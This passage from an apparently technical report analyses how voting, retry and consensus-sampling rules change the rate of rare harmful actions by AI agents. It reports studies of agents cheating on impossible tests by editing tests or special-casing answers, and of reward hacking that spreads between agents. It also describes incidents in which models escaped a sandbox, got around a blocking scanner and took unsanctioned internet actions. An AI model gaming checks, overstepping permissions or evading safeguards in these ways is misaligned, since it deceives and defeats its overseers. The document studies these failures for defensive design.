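Voting makes a rare behavior less likely at each step, but the remaining chance adds up over a long run. The table shows the chance of at least one unwanted deletion when each sample independently has a 1 percent chance of proposing one, as in case A.

| Rule at each step | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 100,000 steps | 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
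| 3 votes of 5 | 1.0% | 9.4% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 4 votes of 7 | 0.03% | 0.34% | 3.4% | 29% |
| 5 votes of 9 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.12% | 1.2% |

Voting among five samples at each step raises the average wait for the first deletion from 100 steps to about 101,500. A run of 10,000 steps still has about a 9 percent chance of a deletion, and a hundred such runs will very probably include at least one. Using seven samples instead of five lowers the deletion rate by a factor of nearly 30. A designer can therefore take enough samples to make a run of any given length fairly safe, but no fixed number is enough for every length.

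Voting can also make an agent slower to recover from a wrong step. Suppose the chances that Rahman and colleagues measured in command-line runs applied in every situation and all the wrong proposals agreed. A vote of five would then cut the chance of a wrong step after a correct one from 5.3 to 0.14 percent, but raise the chance after a wrong one from 58 to 65 percent. Stretches of wrong steps would start about one-fortieth as often but last 2.9 steps on average instead of 2.4. A harness could stop voting and ask a person once it detects a wrong step.

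### The ahead-by-k rule

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known test of voting at every step. The system, MAKER, divides a task so that each model call handles a single step. It then discards suspicious replies and votes on the rest. Most of the team works at the technology company Cognizant.

At each step, MAKER samples answers until one has *k* more votes than any other, so the number of votes varies. This rule is called first-to-ahead-by-*k*. If *k* is three, the step ends after three samples when they all agree and takes more samples when they don't. The rule comes from the sequential probability ratio test, a statistical method that collects data until the evidence reaches a chosen strength.

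Suppose each sample is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong samples give the same wrong answer. This is the worst case, because wrong votes that scatter are less likely to win. Take any sequence of votes in which the wrong answer wins by *k*. If every vote in it is swapped, the right answer wins by *k* instead. The original sequence has *k* more wrong votes than right ones, so it is ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k* times as probable as the swapped one. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so it is also the ratio between the total chances of a wrong and a right result. The chance that the right answer wins is therefore

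1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

If *p* is 0.99, the odds that the vote picks the right answer are 99^*k* to one. With *k* at three, the vote picks a wrong answer about once in 970,000 steps, compared with once in 101,500 for a three-out-of-five vote. Both rules need only slightly more than three samples per step on average, if the three-out-of-five vote stops once an answer has three votes.

A task of *s* steps succeeds only if the vote at every step does, so its chance of success is the formula above raised to the power *s*. With 1,048,575 steps and a *p* of 0.99, a run that requires a lead of three votes at each step fails about 66 percent of the time, because it has slightly more than one expected error. Requiring a lead of four lowers the failure rate to about 1 percent and takes about 4.1 samples per step on average instead of 3.1.

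The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. At a *p* of 0.99, each extra vote of lead makes an error 99 times rarer, so it allows a run 99 times as long at the same risk. Samples that are less often right need a much larger lead. For a 95 percent chance of completing 1,048,575 steps without an error, the formula gives these figures:

| Chance that a sample is right | Required lead | Average samples per step |
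|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |
| 50% or less | none is enough | none is enough |

The cost also depends on how many steps each call handles. If a model writes out many steps at once, one mistake spoils the whole sample, and correct samples become too scarce to build a lead in the vote. In Meyerson and colleagues' formula, assigning *m* steps to each call multiplies the total cost by about 1/*p*^(*m*−1). If *p* is 0.99, assigning 1,000 steps to each call would cost about 23,000 times as much as assigning one.

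### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks, the shortest solution takes 2^*D* − 1 moves, so 20 disks require 1,048,575 (Cognizant, 2025). Language models working alone had usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks and failed with more.

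Each model call received the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the positions of all the disks. The strategy alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The model replied with the next move and the resulting positions, and the system voted on both together. The winning positions went into the next call, but the reasoning behind them did not. An early reply could therefore influence a later one only through the disks, which removes the main cause of case C.

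The researchers first measured each model's error rate on a sample of moves. The rate hardly changed as they added disks, so individual moves were no harder in longer puzzles. They chose OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering, because it had the lowest projected cost among the commercial models. OpenAI's o3-mini made fewer errors but cost more. They calculated that a lead of three votes would be enough. The first sample at each step used a temperature of zero and the others 0.1, so MAKER combined restricted token sampling with voting on steps.

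The run completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error, which is about what the formula predicts. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, roughly what the researchers measured for short replies, requiring a lead of three votes would let a wrong move through in only about 0.1 percent of such runs. A simpler rule, in which the first answer to reach three votes wins, would also have solved the puzzle.

### Errors that samples share

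The formula assumes that *p* is the same at every step, which wasn't quite true in the experiment. The move at step 10,241 took 18 votes to decide. If every sample had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, even a run of a million moves would almost never include one that needed so many votes.

At that step, the prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top. In some replies, the model read one of the lists in reverse, took disk 14 for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. These replies gave the same move but differed in where they put disk 13 in the new list. The system compared whole answers, so it counted them as two candidates, which made it harder for either to catch up with the correct one. The correct answer won, and further samples confirmed that it was more common.

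MAKER's filter removed many errors of this kind before the vote. It discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and sampled a new one. The researchers had noticed that a model that has gone wrong tends to write long replies. In one example, the model misread the top of a peg, found three legal moves where the strategy implied there would be only one, and repeated the same reasoning until it reached the limit of 2,048 tokens. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 percent of the time.

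Long or badly formatted replies were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but they made errors more likely to coincide at the same step. If errors were independent, the first two samples would both be wrong at only one or two of the million steps. The actual number was much higher when the system accepted long replies and repaired badly formatted ones, and it fell when the system discarded them. An earlier check of 10,000 random moves found none that the model got wrong twice. But at an error rate near 1 in 1,000, independent errors would coincide only about once in a hundred such checks, so the check could have detected only fairly widespread shared errors.

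*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) has a simple way to represent shared errors. With probability *q*, a step puts all the voters in a bad state, where each is wrong with probability *r* instead of the usual *p*, here meaning the chance of an error. If H(*x*) is the chance that a vote goes wrong when each voter is wrong with probability *x*, the overall error rate is

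(1 − *q*)H(*p*) + *q*H(*r*)

Adding voters brings H(*p*) toward zero. But if *r* is above one half, it also brings H(*r*) toward one, so the error rate per step levels off at *q*. Suppose one step in 100,000 puts the voters in a state where each is wrong 90 percent of the time. A run of 10,000 steps then has about a 9.5 percent chance of an error, however many samples the harness draws. Requiring a larger lead to win the vote has the same limit.

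The error-free run puts a rough upper bound on *q* for this model and puzzle. If the majority vote had reliably been wrong on one move in 350,000, the run would have had only about a 5 percent chance of finishing without an error.

A rule that stops early can also settle too soon. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), which applies the same statistical test to models that discuss a question, lists quick agreement on a confident wrong answer as an expected failure. In simulation, this happened about 1.6 percent of the time. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using different models and rewording the prompt for each sample, so that an odd feature of one wording doesn't mislead them all.

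### From the puzzle to real work

Several features of the puzzle made voting easier than it would be in most agent tasks. Each arrangement of the disks had exactly one correct next move, and the prompt supplied the strategy for finding it. The arrangement also contained everything that mattered about earlier moves, whereas a coding agent may need to remember why it rejected an approach hours ago. Correct answers matched exactly, so the system could count them without judging whether differently worded answers meant the same thing.

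The experiment also measured slips, such as reading a list backwards. The model had no reason to do anything except follow the strategy, and no opportunity to do harm. Like any vote, MAKER's would not stop case B behavior. Meyerson and colleagues argue, but did not test, that small steps should still improve safety because each call sees and controls very little, which makes calls easier to isolate and audit, and collusion harder. But a call that sees only one small step may be unable to tell that the whole task is harmful.

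Some of the benefit may come from dividing the task rather than from voting. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a study of 23,392 agent attempts, concludes that the most effective way to make a long task reliable is to divide it and restart the agent at each boundary. A memory aid that carried information forward never improved reliability on long tasks and reduced it for six of ten models. Dividing a task requires finding the right division first, and Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether all important problems have one.

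They began work on this with multiplication. Calls to gpt-4.1-mini proposed ways to split a problem into simpler ones, and other calls voted on the proposals and on the results. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and about 95 percent of the six-digit ones. Each problem has a single correct answer, and solving it has no effects outside the model, so this work extends the method to planning but not to acting.

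Two later papers discuss MAKER but do not repeat its million-step run. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) identifies the same principle in MAKER as in its own theory of dividing and cross-checking work, but describes the resemblance as only structural, because MAKER relies on repeated random samples rather than deterministic checks. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) describe massive redundancy of this kind as often prohibitively expensive.

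Lee and colleagues also tried voting before each step of a more open-ended task. Their agents, which ran on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, clicked, typed and scrolled on websites. At each step the harness sampled several actions, used another model call to merge those that meant the same thing, and took a plurality vote.

| Samples per step | Success on WebArena-Lite | Success on Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
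| 1 | 38.8% | 22.6% |
| 5 | 42.4% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 43.2% | 17.9% |
| 20 | 43.0% | 15.1% |

On WebArena-Lite, whose tasks took 8 to 12 steps on average, voting helped a little at first, but adding more samples brought no further gain. Ten samples used nearly ten times as many tokens as one. On Online-Mind2Web, whose tasks averaged 17.4 steps, more voting made the agent worse. Lee and colleagues suspect that votes split among similar actions in the longer tasks. Another possible reason is that the most common action was often wrong, so voting over more samples would choose it more reliably. The exact figures for Online-Mind2Web are uncertain because each setting was run only once and a language model judged the results.

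Votes also split when the answers are code. According to *DIANOIA* (2026), voting among five samples raised success by only 2 percentage points on a set of short programming problems and by half a point on a test of calling software functions. Correct answers came in many variants, so no single variant gathered many votes.

Disagreement among the samples can still be useful. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, failed runs had more divided votes than successful ones, and the gap widened at later steps. They therefore kept the vote when one action was clearly ahead and used another model call, an arbiter, to choose when the vote was close. With five samples per step and the best threshold they tried for a close vote, this raised success to 47.9 percent on WebArena-Lite and 32.0 percent on Online-Mind2Web. The average over all thresholds on WebArena-Lite was 45.6 percent.

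An arbiter that always had the final say could do harm. In one run, nine of ten samples agreed on an action, but the arbiter chose the tenth sample's proposal and the task failed. Across 495 attempts, the agent succeeded in 46.9 percent of those where the arbiter never overruled a clear majority, and in 35.0 percent of the others. Harder tasks may account for some of that gap. The arbiter matters for rare behavior because it can choose an action that only one sample proposed, so the vote no longer keeps the model's rare actions out of the run.

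Bhandari and colleagues had one model propose four or eight actions at each step and a stronger model choose among them, with no vote. On 89 terminal tasks, this raised the success rate of Qwen3.6-35B from 47.5 percent to 52.8 percent with four proposals and 55.2 percent with eight. The larger K2-Horizon gained less, rising from 73.3 percent to 77.9 percent with four proposals and 76.7 percent with eight. Runs became 40 to 50 percent shorter, but the models wrote 3.6 to 8.7 times as much text.

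The shorter runs gave rare behavior fewer chances to occur, but the chosen actions also contained more commands per step, so the drop in steps overstates the drop in exposure. A language model that reviewed runs on 36 of the harder tasks found that agents repeated failed commands much less often with a selector. It flagged risky actions in 10 percent of Qwen3.6's ordinary runs and about 3 percent of its runs with a selector. For K2-Horizon, the share rose from 3 to about 4 percent. Neither change was statistically significant, and there were too few runs to detect a change in behavior that occurs once in thousands of steps.

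## Rules under which one sample is enough

In one of the web experiments, an arbiter chose an action that only one of ten samples had proposed, whereas a majority vote would have required six. Requiring one sample and requiring six are both *k*-of-*n* rules, under which the harness draws *n* samples and carries out an action if at least *k* of them propose it. A majority vote of five is the three-of-five rule, and *any-of-n acceptance* is the rule with *k* set to one.

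### How many samples must agree

Suppose that each sample has a 1 percent chance of proposing to delete files without asking, as in case A, and that the harness draws five samples at each step.

| Samples that must propose the deletion | Chance per step | Chance in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 4.9% | over 99.9% |
| At least two | 0.098% | 62% |
| At least three | 0.00099% | 1.0% |
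| At least four | 1 in 20 million | 0.005% |
| All five | 1 in 10 billion | 0.00001% |

Each extra vote the harness requires makes the deletion between 50 and 500 times rarer. If one sample is enough, the deletion is nearly five times as common as it would be without parallel sampling.

Each rule also has a turning point, a per-sample probability below which it makes a behavior rarer and above which it makes the behavior more common. For five samples, the turning point is 50 percent if three must agree, about 87 percent if four must, and about 13 percent if two are enough. A behavior with a 20 percent chance per sample falls to 5.8 percent under a majority vote and rises to 26 percent under the two-of-five rule. Any-of-*n* acceptance has no turning point and makes every behavior more common unless the behavior is already certain or impossible.

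The harness can let any one sample veto an action, so that a single objection stops an action that a majority vote would allow. This can help when a nearly full disk leads 95 percent of samples to propose deletion. With a veto, the deletion goes ahead 77 percent of the time with five samples and 8 percent with fifty. A veto does nothing if every sample proposes the deletion, as in the pure form of case B.

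Vetoes also stop harmless actions. If 1 percent of samples vote against an ordinary file edit, letting any one of five samples veto it blocks 4.9 percent of such edits, or about 49 in a run of 1,000 steps. A harness might respond to each veto by drawing five new samples, but one redraw raises the probability of the deletion on the full disk from 77 to 95 percent.

### Undeclared any-of-n acceptance

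Many systems effectively follow a rule few designers would choose, such as deleting files whenever one sample in a hundred proposes it, because some component retries until it gets a result.

The most familiar case is a coding agent that edits a program, runs the tests and tries again until they pass. When the first nineteen versions fail, the user receives only the twentieth. If that version passes because the agent wrote the expected answers into the program, one sample was enough for the cheating to reach the user. One sample is also enough when the software generates many candidate answers and returns the first one that a checker approves.

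When agents share an environment, one sample from any of them can also be enough to affect them all. If a hundred agents can write to the same drive, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deleting a shared folder, they have a 9.5 percent chance of losing it.

A single agent can produce the same effect by trying again after each refusal. Suppose a language model screens requests for access and wrongly approves 10 percent of those it should refuse. If its decisions are independent, an agent that asks up to twenty times has an 88 percent chance of getting through. A fixed rule would refuse the same request every time, but the agent could still look for another route.

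The harness affects how persistent an agent is. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models became more likely to repeat a failed command when the harness kept the command and its error message in the history. It tested ways to stop the repetition, but warned that if commands have side effects, an agent that keeps trying new ones after several failures may do more damage than one that gets stuck.

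Any-of-*n* acceptance is the right rule when a few of the samples are good and the checker can recognize them. If a model finds the correct repair in 5 percent of samples and the tests accept only correct repairs, 60 samples will include a correct one about 95 percent of the time. Systems that keep the best of several runs, such as Scout, rely on the same effect, and their results depend on what the checker accepts.

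### What a filter does to a rare behavior

Let *p* be the share of samples that show a behavior. Let *a* be the chance that the checker accepts a sample with the behavior, and *b* the chance that it accepts one without it. A share *p*·*a* of all samples shows the behavior and passes, and a share (1 − *p*)·*b* passes without it. The behavior's share among accepted results is therefore

*p*·*a* / (*p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*b*)

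Suppose an agent cheats on a hard programming task in 1 percent of attempts. The cheats pass the tests 90 percent of the time because the agent wrote them to pass, and honest attempts pass 1 percent of the time. Out of 100,000 attempts, 900 of the 1,000 cheats pass, and 990 of the 99,000 honest attempts pass. Cheats make up 900 of the 1,890 accepted results, or about 48 percent.

The filter multiplies the odds of the behavior by the ratio of the two acceptance rates, *a*/*b*, which is 90 here. The following examples show how the filter's effect varies with this ratio for a behavior that occurs in 1 percent of samples.

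| Situation | Accepted with the behavior (*a*) | Accepted without it (*b*) | Share among accepted results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 90% | 90% | 1% |
| Hard task | 90% | 1% | 48% |
| Impossible task | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| Tests that catch most cheats | 1% | 50% | 0.02% |

If the attempts are independent, allowing more retries doesn't change the share, but the user receives a result more often. On the hard task, a single attempt produces an accepted cheat 0.9 percent of the time. This rises to 8 percent with up to ten attempts and 47 percent with up to 200.

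By the same arithmetic, retrying a step until an evaluator passes it can reduce failures. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) analyzes robots that retry this way. In its example, the robot succeeds at each step 85 percent of the time and the evaluator judges 90 percent of attempts correctly. The evaluator then passes 76.5 percent of attempts as true successes and 1.5 percent as undetected failures, so failures make up only 1.9 percent of what passes, compared with 15 percent of all attempts. The paper warns that a robot that repeats the same approach may keep failing, so its retries can help less than independent draws would.

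When a system scores every candidate and keeps the highest, adding candidates raises the chance that at least one has an inflated score. If the checker wrongly gives 1 percent of candidates the top score, one of them wins 4.9 percent of the time among five candidates and 53 percent of the time among 75. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that adding candidates increasingly favored those whose predicted scores were too high, in models that control robots from camera images and instructions. Choosing at random, weighted toward higher scores, helped modestly. Weak weighting ignored useful information in the scores, and weighting so strong that the top score nearly always won brought the problem back.

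Selecting among samples can inflate scores even without training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training with test suites whose ordinary gaps let some wrong programs pass. It attributes the resulting score inflation mainly to selection among errors the model already made, not to new ways of cheating. It also cites work by Zhou in which a model judged the answers, and keeping the highest-rated of several samples inflated scores without changing the model that produced them.

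A good selector can avoid the problem. In the terminal tasks of Bhandari and colleagues, the model that chose among the proposed actions was told to look for genuine progress. In a review, only 17 of about 2,300 passing attempts were judged to be reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task), and the number did not grow with selection. Most of these tasks were solvable, though, so attempts could also pass without reward hacking.

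### Tasks that only cheating can pass

An agent can reach a point in ordinary work where no honest attempt will succeed. From then on, *b* is zero, and any result that passes is false. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that coding agents usually kept working past that point, and that in 26 percent of failed runs they claimed success with fake evidence.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates this situation on purpose. It takes short programming problems from LiveCodeBench and repairs to real software from SWE-bench, and uses a language model to alter the tests so that they contradict the written specification. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong answer. In the "conflicting" version, two tests require different outputs for the same input. Agents are told to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so any agent that passes has cheated.

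GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off software repairs, 54 percent of the conflicting ones and 2.9 percent of the one-off short problems. Some agents cheated by editing the tests, and others wrote code that recognized a test and returned the expected answer. A few redefined equality so that any comparison would succeed. Cheating was common on the software repairs, so the results don't show how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks.

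Zhong and colleagues also let agents submit up to ten times, with feedback on the failed tests. This raised the average cheating rate on conflicting repairs from 33 to 38 percent and the pass rate on the original, solvable repairs from 80 to 83 percent. If each submission had been an independent draw with a 33 percent chance of cheating, an agent using all ten would have cheated at least once 98 percent of the time. The small increase suggests that whether an agent cheats depends mostly on the model and the task, as in case B.

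Letting agents end the task by flagging it for a human had a much larger effect. It cut GPT-5's cheating rate on conflicting repairs from 54 to 9 percent and that of OpenAI's o3 from 49 to 12 percent. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

Experiments with 2026 models disagree about whether failure itself pushes an agent toward cheating. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) gave the altered LiveCodeBench problems to three Claude models, with up to three submissions each. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7 percent of the problems, Opus 5.5 on 2.8 percent and Haiku 5.5 on 1.7 percent. Cheating came early, typically at the fourth turn, and in 16 of 55 cases before the agent had run any test. The number of consecutive failed tests distinguished cheating runs from honest ones no better than chance. When Ghosh repeated 20 of the problems, Sonnet cheated again on all six where it had cheated before, and on four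 others, so retrying the same problem doesn't give independent draws.

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) used 20 simple Python tasks with one contradictory test each. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 percent of attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65 percent. Repeated failure and criticism raised cheating among these three models from 68 to 86 percent. This comparison was exploratory, and the preregistered test of pressure was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Sonnet 5.5 never cheated here but did on 43 percent of Ghosh's one-off problems, so a model's cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks is evidently a poor guide to its rate on another.

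*Breaking Bad* (2026) looked for a pattern of activity inside models that represents a task going badly. In 85 percent of cheating runs, the pattern was stronger in the three turns before the cheat than ten to twenty turns earlier. But 73 percent of honest runs also reached the level at which other runs cheated. Pressure may therefore matter more in long tasks, where it has time to build, than in Ghosh's short ones, where the model can see the contradictory test at once.

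One sentence in the instructions often reduced cheating more than any of these factors. Telling Sonnet 5.5 not to special-case tests cut its cheats from 22 to 1 on the same 60 problems. In Ozer and Nti's tasks, there was no cheating in any of 280 attempts once the instructions said that the specification takes priority and that reporting a conflict is acceptable. Such a sentence lowers *p*, so fewer cheats reach the filter.

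### One accepted cheat in a shared record

These experiments tested agents one at a time. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave similar programming problems with one faulty test to teams whose members could read one another's submissions. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7 percent of the time when working alone. At that rate, a team of 16 independent agents would have a 69 percent chance of at least one cheat in the first round. In the teams, each agent actually cheated 33 percent of the time in the first round, because the team instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted.

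Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the shared record, 94 percent also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. A single accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's rate from 9 to 86 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid added an AI reviewer that approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing them. With voting before each step, the losing proposals are discarded before the agent continues. A harness that filters several agents' work can get the same protection by hiding rejected samples from the other agents. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so these rates reflect how cheating spreads more than how often it starts.

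### Consensus sampling

Some harmful outputs look exactly like harmless ones, such as an image that hides a secret message or a long program with a planted weakness, so a checker can't detect them. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a rule that compares the probabilities several models assign to the same output, without inspecting the output itself. The rule assumes that some number of the models are safe, but doesn't require knowing which.

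Here *k* is the number of models, *s* is the number assumed to be safe, and *R* is the maximum number of rounds. The algorithm works as follows.

1. Pick one of the *k* models at random and draw an output from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the *k* models would give this output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the *s* smallest of these numbers, divided by the average of all *k*.
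4. If the output is rejected, start again. After *R* rejections, abstain and return nothing.

An output to which only one model assigns a high probability is unlikely to be accepted, because the average in the numerator includes the other models' low probabilities. An output is always accepted if all the models assign it the same probability.

The algorithm's risk, meaning its chance of returning an unsafe output, is at most *R* times the average risk of the *s* safest models. In any round, the chance of drawing a particular output is its average probability across all *k* models. Multiplying by the acceptance probability replaces this average with the average of the *s* smallest probabilities, which can't be larger than the average over the *s* safest models. Adding up all the unsafe outputs shows that the risk in one round is at most the average risk of the *s* safest models, so the risk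 over *R* rounds is at most *R* times that. The proof doesn't require a list of the unsafe outputs.

For example, suppose that two models delete files without asking 0.1 percent of the time and otherwise ask, while a third always deletes. Picking a model at random leads to deletion 33 percent of the time. Consensus sampling with *s* at two and *R* at ten abstains 0.1 percent of the time and deletes about 0.2 percent of the time, below its guaranteed limit of 1 percent. A majority vote with one sample from each model would also delete 0.2 percent of the time, so the algorithm has no advantage in a choice between two actions. It is better for long outputs, where two samples almost never match and a vote therefore almost never produces a majority.

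Consensus sampling doesn't suppress a rare behavior that the models share. If the three models are copies of one that deletes files 1 percent of the time, their probabilities are always equal, the algorithm accepts the first sample, and the rate stays at 1 percent. A majority vote of three samples would cut the rate to 0.03 percent.

The algorithm also needs the models to overlap, giving substantial probability to the same outputs. With *R* rounds, the chance of abstaining is (1 − *Z*)^*R*, where *Z* is the sum over all outputs of the average of the *s* smallest probabilities the models give each output. If *Z* is 0.1, the algorithm abstains 35 percent of the time with ten rounds and 0.5 percent with fifty, but the guarantee is five times weaker with fifty rounds than with ten. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models may overlap very little on long texts, because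 small differences in style multiply from word to word. They expect more overlap on yes-or-no decisions and tightly specified answers, so the method may suit short agent commands better than long programs.

The experiments were small. In one, two ordinary sources and one that hid a credit card number in its images responded to 30 prompts. Choosing a source at random would give an image with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and its abstentions fell from 37 percent with one round to zero with four. The source that hid the numbers was deliberately easy to expose, because it gave probability one to its own image and zero to every other.

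The guarantee applies to each call separately, and Kalai and colleagues list the accumulation of risk over repeated calls as a limitation. If the safe models have an average risk of one in a million per call and *R* is four, the limit is four in a million per call, which allows a 33 percent chance of at least one unsafe output over 100,000 calls. If each call has a 0.1 percent chance of abstaining, a run of 1,000 calls has a 63 percent chance of at least one abstention. A harness that reruns the algorithm after an abstention effectively raises *R*, and an agent that retries until it gets an answer has no limit on the number of rounds.

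### Removing the abstentions

A follow-up paper, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), introduces Reliable Consensus Sampling, which always returns an output, even after *R* rejections. The method saves every rejected output with its acceptance probability. If all the rounds fail, it takes the outputs that came closest to acceptance (at most *s* of them) and returns the one whose largest *n* − *s* probabilities have the highest sum, where *n* is the number of models.

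The risk is now at most *R* times the average risk of the *s* safest models, plus (1 − *Z*)^*R* times the chance that this last stage picks an unsafe output. The paper argues that the added term becomes negligible as *R* grows, which is true if the models overlap substantially. If they hardly overlap, the original algorithm would nearly always abstain, while the new one nearly always returns an output from the last stage, which has no useful limit on its risk.

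The paper's "safe rate" is the share of cases in which a safe model produced the final response, so abstentions lower the original method's score. When unsafe models were in the minority, the safe rate was 20 percent for the original method and 83 percent for the new one. But the original method abstained in 72 percent of cases, so it returned an unsafe model's response in only about 8 percent. The new method, which never abstains, was more useful but returned an unsafe model's response in about 17 percent of cases, roughly twice as often. The unsafe models were simulated by altering the safe models' probabilities, so neither figure predicts how real models would behave.

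### Comparing the rules

| Rule | What it follows | What it costs | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of *n* samples | The tail | *n* samples, often spread over retries or agents | Any harmful behavior with a small chance |
| First result a checker accepts | Whatever passes most easily, in the mode or the tail | One check per attempt | Cheats that pass more easily than honest work |
| Highest score among *n* | Increasingly the tail as *n* grows | *n* samples and their scores | Candidates that the checker overrates |
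| Majority of *n* | The mode | *n* samples at every step | A harmful mode, or errors that samples share |
| All *n* must agree | The mode, unless a rare objection stops it | *n* samples and more interruptions | Harm that every sample proposes, or retries after a veto |
| Consensus sampling | What the models have in common | Up to *R* draws, each compared across *k* models, and abstentions | Faults that the models share, or too little overlap |

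A harness can use different rules for different actions. It could let the agent read files on a single sample and require five samples to agree before an irreversible action. If about eight steps in a run of 1,000 are irreversible, as Anthropic's estimate suggests, this takes only 32 extra model calls per run. If each sample has a 1 percent chance of objecting to a harmless action, the rule would interrupt one about once every two or three runs. But the harness has to recognize an irreversible action before carrying it out, and a command that looks like routine cleanup may delete the only copy of a file.

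## Incidents in long-running agents

Incident reports describe the steps that went wrong but seldom include a count of similar steps that went well. Without that count, it is hard to tell whether a failure was a rare sample at an ordinary step (case A), behavior that an unusual situation nearly always produces (case B), or the result of an early wrong decision that the agent stuck to (case C). The published accounts of three incidents from the summer of 2026 have enough detail to narrow the possibilities, but none is conclusive.

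### A model that kept trying

In July 2026, OpenAI described an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model took unwanted actions that pre-deployment evaluations had missed, and OpenAI paused access to it.

One failure occurred on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a real improvement and had been instructed to post results only to the company's Slack. The benchmark's rules call for a public submission on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment that should have kept it off outside sites, and then published the result. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already read it, and six later record entries cite it.

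In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When an automated scanner blocked the attempt, the model worked around the scanner and stated this openly in both its comments to the user and its reasoning.

Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met such restrictions. The new one "often kept trying", so persistence was common and perhaps its most likely response. OpenAI gives no counts, so "often" could mean 30 percent of the time or 90 percent. Success on any single attempt was probably rare. For example, if each attempt to get around a restriction had a 1 in 200 chance of working, a model that made 300 independent attempts would get through 78 percent of the time under any-of-*n* acceptance, where one success is enough. If persistence is the most likely response, a majority vote at each step would approve every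 new attempt.

This also helps explain why the evaluations missed the problem. A test that ends after 20 minutes can't record a breach that takes an hour. OpenAI concluded that evaluations should match the length of real runs, and it built new ones from the failures it had seen. It had also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and training against this kept the model within its limits for longer. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole run rather than one action at a time and can pause the session until the user has looked at it.

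OpenAI tested the monitor on a small set of replayed tasks. A replay need not repeat the original act, but these contained enough misaligned actions for OpenAI to report that the new safeguards caught considerably more of them. If each original act had had only a 1 percent chance of occurring at an ordinary step, a small set of replays would have produced almost none. The model therefore probably misbehaved fairly often in those situations, which suggests case B, or case C if the replays also restored the model's earlier reasoning.

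OpenAI judged all the actions the monitor missed to be of low severity. In one, the model ran a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on a machine, and the command failed only because it timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks that followed. It didn't give the number of runs in those weeks, so it is hard to judge how strong this evidence is.

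### Ten runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar problem in late July. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents based on seven models made 122 attempts at a hard cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

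Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2 percent, but with so few events the true rate is uncertain. The 95 percent Wilson interval, which suits small samples, is 4.5 to 14.4 percent.

The 19 actions were not independent. If each had occurred in a randomly chosen run, they would have been spread across about 18 of the 122 runs, and the chance of all 19 occurring in ten or fewer runs would be less than one in 10 million. AISI also describes the actions as clustered and attributes most of them to one sustained line of activity by one agent.

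Part of the clustering comes from differences between models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs (95% interval) | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% (11–35%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% (0.5–15%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% (0–8%) | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% (4.5–14.4%) | 19 |

The overall figure of 8.2 percent therefore describes none of the models well. It depends on how many runs AISI gave Mythos 5 and would have been higher if Mythos 5 had done all of them.

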